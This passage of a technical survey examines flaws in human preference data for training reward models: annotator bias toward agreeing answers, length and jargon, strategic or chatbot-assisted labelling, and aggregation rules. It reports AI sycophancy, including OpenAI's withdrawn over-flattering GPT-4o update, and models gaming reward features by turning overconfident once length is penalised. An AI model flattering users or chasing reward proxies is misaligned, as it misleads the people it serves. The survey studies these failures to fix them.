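Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common if responses with that behaviour have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than those without it. At low β, this is roughly a comparison of average rewards. At high β, a few responses with exceptionally high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and 1% score 3. If half of all responses agree before optimisation, the share rises to 70% at β = 1 but falls to 20% at β = 3, because the corrections that score 3 become most of the responses.

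One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used factual questions with a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" added. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

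They then used best-of-N to test whether this predicts behaviour. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The best-of-N result follows partly from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It is still informative, because the answers used for sorting came from a different language model. A larger concern is that Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answers with different instructions, one asking for support and the other for accuracy. The answers may also differ in warmth, confidence or length, and the reward models may have responded to those differences. The experiment didn't examine the labels used to train the reward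 models, so it is better evidence for the link from reward to behaviour than for the link from annotators to reward.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example, the smallest penalty that prevents amplification is 0.3, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead. This keeps agreement at the original 50%, whereas unbiased labels would have lowered it to 8%. The remedy also requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them, and annotators' votes don't provide that.

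### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

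With thumbs-up ratings, the person who states a belief also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this rewards sycophancy more than having someone else judge, because users who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI's checks before release also show how a shared bias can go unnoticed. OpenAI reported that standard evaluations looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the new model. But a trial that asks users what they like cannot reveal that they like flattery too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

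### Length, structure and jargon

Annotators can also reward features unrelated to the user's beliefs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then compared the two versions of each answer, on 100 questions per feature, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

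Four reward models preferred the longer version 60% of the time and the version with more structure 90% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39% of pairs across all five features, and on more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. Three language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

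A strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error. The reward models' preference for lists was the strongest of the five, but it led to the fewest disagreements with people, who liked the lists too. We can't tell from this comparison whether people are right to like lists, because it uses their majority vote as the standard.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. These rates don't prove that annotators were biased, since the structured responses may have been better in other ways.

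Even so, a slight preference like the one for jargon can have a large effect on a reward model. In Bradley-Terry, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of only 0.18, but a reward model that learns this difference will always score the answer with jargon higher when two answers are otherwise equal. Best-of-N would then select the answer with jargon whenever the answers are close in other respects.

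### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these preferences with extra training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that response. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, where the training had overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

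A correction can also reduce the bias it targets but make the model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token of length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The penalty caused these changes, since the same training without it left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

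Their explanation is that a confident tone, like length, is partly correlated with quality in the reward model. Training reinforces any change that raises the reward, so once longer answers no longer raise it, training shifts answers toward other features that still do.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that only moved the problem, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. The fixed set represents answers from before the new training, but the problem appears in the answers the language model learns to write afterwards. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it worked. They recommend optimising language models against the corrected reward and then measuring several features of the new answers,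 including length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

### Why the votes cannot reveal a shared bias

Neither latent truth model would detect the annotators' bias toward answers that agree. In the sycophancy example, Bradley-Terry fits the labels perfectly, because they are exactly what unbiased annotators would produce if agreeing answers really were 0.8 points better.

Dawid-Skene does no better. Suppose that on 80% of pairs, annotators choose the better response 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the user holds a false belief, and annotators choose the response that agrees with it 90% of the time. Apart from this shared tendency, their errors are independent. One expert ignores the user's belief and is right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair.

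| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary annotator | 74% | 90% |
| The expert | 90% | 74% |

Dawid-Skene takes the response that ordinary annotators lean towards as the true label, so it exactly reverses the two accuracies. In the earlier example with length-followers, the two experts agreed with each other more often than the fitted model predicted, but here the fitted model explains every pattern of votes. A second expert would create the same kind of excess agreement, but the votes still wouldn't be enough to tell which group was right.

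### Evidence from outside the votes

As in the length example, a small set of trusted answers would expose the problem if they come from someone who doesn't share the bias. With many ordinary annotators, Dawid-Skene would give every label in this example a probability close to 1, although one in five is wrong. Checking 20 random pairs would reveal about four errors, where the model predicts almost none. For factual questions, the person checking can consult a source instead of relying on an impression.

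A developer who already suspects a particular bias can use a targeted set of examples to help find the labels responsible. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how a reward model's errors on a trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. A label is suspect if the errors would increase. They looked for length bias with a trusted set in which the better answer was also concise, and for sycophancy with only 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective.

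They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, after changing 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. It was better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection techniques at finding the changed labels. When they applied it to the original dataset, people judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. The other 53 may reflect the trusted set's own slant. If the concise answer always wins in that set, the method may also flag labels that correctly favour a longer answer.

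An experiment on the annotators could measure a bias without an answer key. A developer could show two groups the same pair of responses, but include the user's false belief in only one group's prompt. In the earlier example, 62% of annotators would choose the correct answer without the belief in the prompt, and 43% would with it. These percentages correspond to score gaps of +0.5 and −0.3, which differ by the bonus of 0.8. With 500 independent labels from each group, the difference would be about six times its standard error.

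This would show that the user's belief changes the labels, but the developer would still have to decide whether it should. A false belief about a drug dose clearly shouldn't. But if the user has just described a bereavement, a response that accepts their view of it may deserve some of the bonus it gets for agreeing.

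## What happens when annotators answer strategically?

The annotators in the earlier examples tried to report what they thought, even when they were wrong or biased. Strategic annotators instead choose labels for their consequences. Some want to influence the trained model, for example by making it friendlier to their political views. Others want to earn as much as possible for as little work as possible.

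Hired annotators usually have more reason to care about pay than about influencing the model. The average MultiPref annotator gave less than half a percent of the dataset's labels, so one dishonest person could hardly change the resulting model. Influence is a bigger concern when only a few people label a sensitive topic, or when a developer trains on ratings from users, who can coordinate their ratings.

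### How a false label can help the person who gives it

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators may have a reason to misreport once they understand how a developer combines their labels. It cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard reward modelling ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does.

Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of responses A, B and C. Two prefer A to B and B to C, and the other three prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, B has eight wins, A has seven and C has none, so B gets the highest score. If the two who rank A first falsely say that C beats B, B drops to six wins and A comes first with seven, even though the false labels don't involve A.

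Neither latent truth model has a term for an annotator's motives. Bradley-Terry treats the two false labels as ordinary noisy choices of a lower-scoring response, and they raise C's score. Dawid-Skene counts them as errors when it is initialized from the majority vote. But it also counts the same two annotators' honest votes for A over B as errors, so it can't distinguish their false labels from their honest preferences.

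### Exaggerating by being consistent

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Under the model, if an annotator's score for a concise response is 1 higher than for a long one, they will choose the concise one 73% of the time. By choosing it every time, the annotator can make the gap look far larger. An honest annotator could have given any one of these labels, so checking them individually would not reveal the exaggeration.

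Exaggeration can make an annotator look more reliable. Suppose that, on a set of pairs, many annotators each choose the concise response 73% of the time. Dawid-Skene then treats the concise response as the true label and estimates their accuracy at 73%, which gives each vote a weight of 1.0. An exaggerator who chooses it 99% of the time gets an estimated accuracy of 99% and a weight of 4.6, enough to outvote four honest annotators.

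*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some conditions, no manipulation works better for an annotator than choosing their preferred response every time. The result assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the trained model faces the same mix of choices as the annotators did, and that it chooses between two responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Under these assumptions, if everyone already chooses their preferred response every time, nobody can gain by lying.

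The last condition is important. In the example with five annotators, the honest labels were perfectly consistent, but an annotator still gained by lying because only the top-scoring response mattered. Reinforcement learning that strongly favours high-scoring responses is closer to that example.

### How much damage one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the model. Each of k annotators has their own reward function, a weighted sum of known features, and labels n pairs. An annotator can answer honestly or as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest reward, averaged over the annotators' true reward functions. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

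They prove that two existing methods fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's reward function and maximises the average. Suppose annotator 1 cares only about practical advice and annotator 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on practical advice and 0 on warmth. Annotator 1 can get B chosen by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like practical advice.

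| | Benefit to annotator 1 | Benefit to annotator 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, honest labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B, honest labels | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answer A, annotator 1 lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, annotator 1 lies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lie raises annotator 1's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the benefit to whoever benefits least.

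The damage can be much worse if an annotator lies about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten annotators would each get a benefit of almost 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while an eleventh would get nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a lot of a feature that is irrelevant to all of them, such as a particular layout. If the eleventh annotator pretends to care about that layout ten times as much as each of the others cares about A, the method chooses B. The other ten then lose a total benefit of almost 10, and the eleventh gains 0.01.

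This example requires the other annotators' preferences to be weak compared with the strongest preference the method allows. Lowering that maximum would reduce the damage, but it would also limit the influence of people who honestly care a great deal.

### What it costs to prevent manipulation

Preventing all manipulation can also lower the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten annotators.

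The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. By this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one fixed voter always gets their first choice. Suppose this voter gets a benefit of 1 from A and slightly less from B, while the other nine voters each get 1 from B and nothing from A. The rule chooses A, which gives a total benefit of 1, although B would have given almost 10. An extension of the theorem covers rules that use chance.

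More options are available if we assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that settling each choice by a separate vote is then strategyproof, and so is picking an annotator at random and following that person's preference. These rules ignore how strongly people feel, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating. But if a few people care enormously about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the random rule will usually follow the majority. In the worst case, the random rule achieves almost none of the possible benefit. It lost only a limited share of that benefit on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

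A developer could also charge people for their influence on the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions fine-tuning methods based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, in which participants pay for the loss their reports impose on others. This might suit companies that share a model, but charging hired annotators for their opinions would be strange.

### Replacing the average with a median

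Suppose five annotators have different preferences about length, where a positive number means that they like longer answers:

| | Annotators' preferences | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | −1.0, −0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.4 |
| The last annotator exaggerates | −1.0, −0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 3.0 | +0.24 | −0.4 |

The last annotator can move from 0.8 to 3.0 by choosing the longer of two otherwise equal responses 95% of the time instead of 69%. This makes the average favour longer answers but doesn't change the median. The annotator could move the median only by claiming to like short answers, which would move it further from their true preference.

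Kleine Buening and colleagues build their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this idea. (An MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

- Estimate each annotator's feature weights from that person's labels.
- Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
- Take the median across annotators for each feature, which gives a range of plausible medians.
- Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

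The method would be strategyproof if it could recover exactly the weights each annotator reports. With limited labels, an estimation error can put a median on the wrong side of zero, so lying might help a little. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs each annotator labels, so labeling four times as many pairs halves it. For this to hold, the pairs must vary enough to reveal each annotator's opinion of every feature.

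The paper also gives an upper bound on how much worse the resulting model can be than the best possible one. With d features, k annotators and n labels from each annotator, the bound is the sum of two terms, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding annotators shrinks the first term but increases the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many labels from each person to keep the second term the same. With MultiPref's 227 annotators and 184 labels each, the second term would be about 17 times an unspecified constant, even for a single feature. The bound would be of no practical use unless that constant is tiny.

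The method also assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, such as giving an answer of any length at any level of detail. Otherwise, a lie about one feature could affect another. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as more annotators join, which isn't true in general. In the earlier 3-to-2 vote, three people mildly preferred A and two strongly preferred B, so the median favoured A and the average favoured B. Adding more people in the same proportions would not move the median closer to the average.

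Poisoning is an extreme attempt at influence, in which someone submits false labels to damage a model or make it behave harmfully. Some training methods limit the damage, but they assume that only a small share of the labels is corrupt. Taking a median also helps against a few attackers, but not against someone who controls most of the accounts.

### Why paying for agreement backfires

Annotators who mainly want money base their answers on the payment rule. Suppose a company pays ten cents whenever an annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague. One annotator thinks B is better but expects 70% of colleagues to say A, so they expect to earn an average of seven cents by saying A and three by saying B.

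If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, agreement rises from 58% to 100%, but the labels no longer show that 30% of people preferred B. The score gap learned by a reward model would grow without limit instead of settling at 0.85. Cohen's kappa could rise to 1, its maximum, because the popular response appears first on some pairs and second on others.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in peer review, where a reviewer who expects the others to accept nearly everything does better by accepting a weak paper. A company can create this incentive without paying for agreement directly. The company that labelled HelpSteer2 removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others, and anyone who expects such a rule has a reason to guess the popular answer.

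### Paying for agreement beyond habit

Peer prediction bases each annotator's payment on other people's answers, but is designed to make honesty the best strategy when the others are honest. In Bayesian truth serum, an early version, annotators also predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Someone with a minority opinion can then earn more by reporting it than by giving the majority answer.

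Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simpler version in 2013 that needs no predictions. It pays two annotators for agreeing on the same pair and subtracts how often their answers match on different pairs. The table assumes that the better response is as likely to appear first as second, and that the same is true of the longer response.

| What all the annotators do | Agreement on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Difference |
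|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always say "first" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

This payment makes guessing and always saying "first" worthless. But annotators who all choose the longer response earn more than those who read carefully.

The 2013 method also assumes that the questions are interchangeable. Comparisons aren't, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) turns this connection into a payment rule. Suppose you say that A beats B. Your payment then depends on two other annotators, one who compares a third response, C, with B and one who compares C with A. You gain if the first says that C beats B, and lose if the second says that C beats A. If A is better than B, C is more likely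 to beat B than to beat A, so an honest answer earns money on average.

For example, if the Bradley-Terry scores are 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, C beats B 73% of the time and beats A 27% of the time. The payment is 2 if only the gain applies, −2 if only the loss applies and 0 otherwise. An annotator therefore earns 0.92 on average by saying that A beats B, and loses 0.92 on average by saying that B beats A.

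The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing strategy while everyone else is honest. Annotators also earn at least as much in this equilibrium as in any other where everyone uses the same strategy. But they would earn exactly as much if everyone reversed their answers, which parallels the mirror-image solutions in Dawid-Skene.

These results rest on several assumptions:

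- If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C by a larger margin than either.
- Before reading the responses, annotators have no reason to expect either one to win.
- Annotators have similar tastes, so it doesn't matter who labels which pair.
- They care only about money, and careful reading costs them no effort.

The last assumption excludes people who want to influence the model. The assumption of similar tastes fails when opinions are polarised. *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want a cheap, stable phone. If the payment to someone in one group depends on the answers of two people in the other, that person may earn more by lying.

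Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, choosing people of similar age and background to fit the assumptions. More than 75% would have earned money for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Even in this favourable group, up to a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money for presumably honest answers.

### When annotators coordinate on something easy to see

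Annotators can also exploit the *Carrot and Stick* rule by choosing the longer response. If they judge quality and are each right 80% of the time, their average payment is 0.24. If they all go by length, their answers are perfectly transitive and they earn 0.67. If length and quality are unrelated, an annotator who judges quality while everyone else goes by length earns nothing on average. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because each annotator in the model knows only their own judgement of the two responses.

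The 2026 paper proposes a simpler rule for people who rank several responses. For each pair, an annotator gains a point for putting the responses in the same order as a colleague and loses one for the opposite order. This rule still pays for agreement, but it encourages honesty if annotators' own judgement is their only clue to which response colleagues will prefer. Honesty is then also the best strategy for annotators who only want to earn enough to be rehired, because it gives them the best chance of reaching any given score.

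The paper suggests shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator to stop annotators from agreeing on a fixed ranking. It acknowledges that they could still use "cheap signals", for example by ranking peer reviews by their authors' institutions instead of their quality. In preference data, length and formatting are such signals. Rephrasing could remove some of them, but annotators would then be judging different text from what the language model wrote.

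### Monitoring annotators and designing their pay

A company can also check annotators' work and pay them according to the results. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator reads a certain share of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. They compare two ways to estimate this share: having an expert label some of the same pairs, and having the annotator label some pairs twice.

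Checking annotators against an expert is inefficient when preferences are close. Suppose a careful annotator and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the same response. They will agree on 58% of pairs, while an annotator who is careful only 80% of the time will agree with the expert on 56%. If the careful annotator repeats their own answers 99% of the time, the other will do so 89% of the time, and this gap is much easier to detect.

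On three real datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate, even under optimistic assumptions. On a fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking several hundred of them every week would cost so much that the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

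Repeating pairs costs less, but it doesn't catch an annotator who always chooses the longer response. The method relies on careless annotators answering at random, and paying them for consistency gives them a reason to follow a simple rule instead.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change whose views the data represent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed such annotators, some majority judgements reversed and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

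Liu and colleagues then compare two kinds of contract. One pays a bonus to annotators whose self-agreement passes a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to self-agreement. They measure how far each falls short of an ideal contract, in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would reduce the shortfall by a little more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with proportional pay.

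The difference comes from risk. A careful annotator can narrowly miss a bonus through bad luck, so one who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept that possibility. With proportional pay, one unlucky result costs the annotator very little. If annotators didn't mind risk, proportional pay could match the ideal contract with any number of checks. These are mathematical results and simulations, so they don't show how real annotators would respond to either contract.

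### Undisclosed use of AI

An annotator can also save effort by asking a chatbot which response is better. The best evidence of this comes from tasks where people write text. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

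The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers use AI. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier estimates for written tasks. One estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models. In the other, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, said they used them for open-ended questions. These figures may not apply to preference labels, because choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing and so gives workers less reason to use AI. But comparing two long technical answers can still be hard work.

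AI use would also be harder to notice in preference labels. Researchers who had seen AI use most often mentioned an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers as signs (64% each). A click doesn't show writing style, and an annotator can hide the speed by waiting before clicking. The usual checks don't help much either, because someone who copies a chatbot may give consistent answers, agree with colleagues who use the same chatbot and do well on gold questions.

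Whether annotators' use of chatbots harms the data depends on what the developer wanted to measure. A chatbot may be better than a tired annotator at spotting a factual error. But if the developer wanted to know what people prefer, the chatbot's labels would reflect a language model's preferences instead.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. It assumes the developer can sample low-effort answers, for example by asking language models the same questions. Two annotators who copy the same chatbot will agree on every pair, but its answers fully explain their agreement. If they read the responses instead, they should agree more often than the chatbot's answers would predict. The check is less useful if the annotators share a chatbot that the developer hasn't sampled, because their agreement could then look like careful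 reading.

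## What is the inferred truth when annotators want different things?

Annotators can be honest, careful and independent of one another and still disagree, because they want different things from an answer. Even then, fitting Dawid-Skene or Bradley-Terry to their votes produces a single winner, and the winner can differ between the two models on the same votes.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job. Answer A tells them what to do, answer B gives the arguments on both sides, and answer C offers only general encouragement. Of 100 annotators, 55 want direct advice and rank A first, then B, then C. The other 45 dislike being told what to do and rank B first, then C, then A. Every annotator compares all three pairs and reports their preferences truthfully.

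| Pair | Votes | Split that Bradley-Terry predicts after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 37–63 |
| A against C | 55–45 | 73–27 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

A wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 145 and C wins 45, so their average win rates are 0.55, 0.725 and 0.225. With C fixed at 0, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. As before, these scores make each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. For example, A's expected wins are 37 against B and 73 against C, which add up to 110. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although 55% prefer A.

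One-coin Dawid-Skene treats each pair as an item with one correct label. Starting from the majority vote, it goes through these steps:

- The majority labels are "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C".
- The 55 annotators match all three labels, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. The other 45 match only "B beats C", so their estimated accuracy is one third.
- An accuracy of 100% gives a vote infinite weight. An accuracy of one third gives it a weight of log(1/2), or −0.69.
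- These weights produce the same labels again, so EM stops.

This time A comes first, and the inferred truth is the 55 annotators' ranking. The other 45 have a negative weight, so their votes for B over A count as evidence for A. Their votes for B over C also count against B, although all 100 annotators agree on that pair. A prior on accuracy would keep the weights finite, but with enough prompts like this one, the minority's weight would still be negative.

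Both models' arithmetic is correct. A would beat either of the other answers in a two-way vote, which is one traditional standard for winning an election. But 45% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is the better compromise. The votes alone don't determine which standard is right.

The Bradley-Terry result also depends on which answers the developer asks annotators to compare, and how often. Without C, A would beat B 55–45 and come first. A would also come first if annotators compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares such decisions to designing a ballot. In alignment, the ballot includes the instructions, the form of the comparison and the set of candidate answers.

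### Bradley-Terry as a voting rule

Bradley-Terry ranks answers by average win rate in general, not just in this example. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood.

The Borda count of response a, out of N responses, is

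BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here P is the share of all votes, whoever cast them, and a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score. Under those conditions, the model scores a higher than b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

The proof needs only the rule about expected wins. For every response a, the fitted scores satisfy

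Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = N × BC(a)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher score always has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, and the argument still holds with the penalty.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it gains customers 3.2 units on average, but 80% of them would vote against it, so the reward model scores a response that mentions the grant 1.39 lower than one that doesn't.

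Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on that distribution's shape. The same-distribution condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other content.

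No method that uses only the votes can always recover the average benefit. In the example about quitting a job, suppose the 45 value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0, while the 55 value B at 1 and C at 0. If the 55 value A at 10, the average benefit is 5.5 for A and 1.45 for B, so A is the better answer. If they value A at only 2, the averages are 1.1 and 1.45, so B is better. The votes are the same in both cases.

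Bradley-Terry can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In the first case, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average benefit, but Bradley-Terry still puts B first.

In effect, the Borda count replaces the strength of each person's feelings about a response with a percentile, the share of other responses that they like less. This gives extreme feelings less weight than an average of benefits would. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Giving strong feelings less weight was harmful in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

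### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that a beats b is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both are meant to measure how much scores vary between people or instructions, not the uncertainty from having too little data.

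This model can describe the votes on A, B and C much better than Bradley-Terry. For example, B could have an average of 1 and C an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, while A has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 20. The model predicts that A beats B 54% of the time and C 56% of the time, while B almost always beats C. The large spread correctly marks A as the divisive answer, but it doesn't settle which answer to give, because A has the higher average and B has the better worst case.

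Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic-HH. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of this dataset and the more harmless one in the other, but the reward model isn't given the instruction. In the average-and-spread version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% when they trained on the harmlessness labels alone. This share fell to 53% on the combined data, so the method detected that the model was missing information.

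They then gave the reward models pairs of one safe and one harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
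| Evenly spaced scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, both, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its range of scores. When responses were judged by their average score, the distributional model was more vulnerable than the standard one. Using the low end helps here because a response that scores very low under one set of instructions is probably dangerous. If the disagreement were about taste, the same rule would favour bland answers that nobody objects to.

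### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could belong to several categories.

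| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answered in 53. It is hard to say that the annotators who chose either one made a mistake.

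Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their evidence is suggestive, because they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Three of the researchers also classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A length difference can also cause errors, for example if an annotator doesn't finish reading the longer response.

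Reward models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones in MultiPref, as described earlier, and the same was largely true in HelpSteer2. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when they agreed that the responses were tied.

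Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between reward scores identifies a disputed pair, using a measure that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even after training on every annotator's label. If the models had learned the true vote shares, evenly split pairs would have had gaps close to zero, and the measure would have been well above 0.5.

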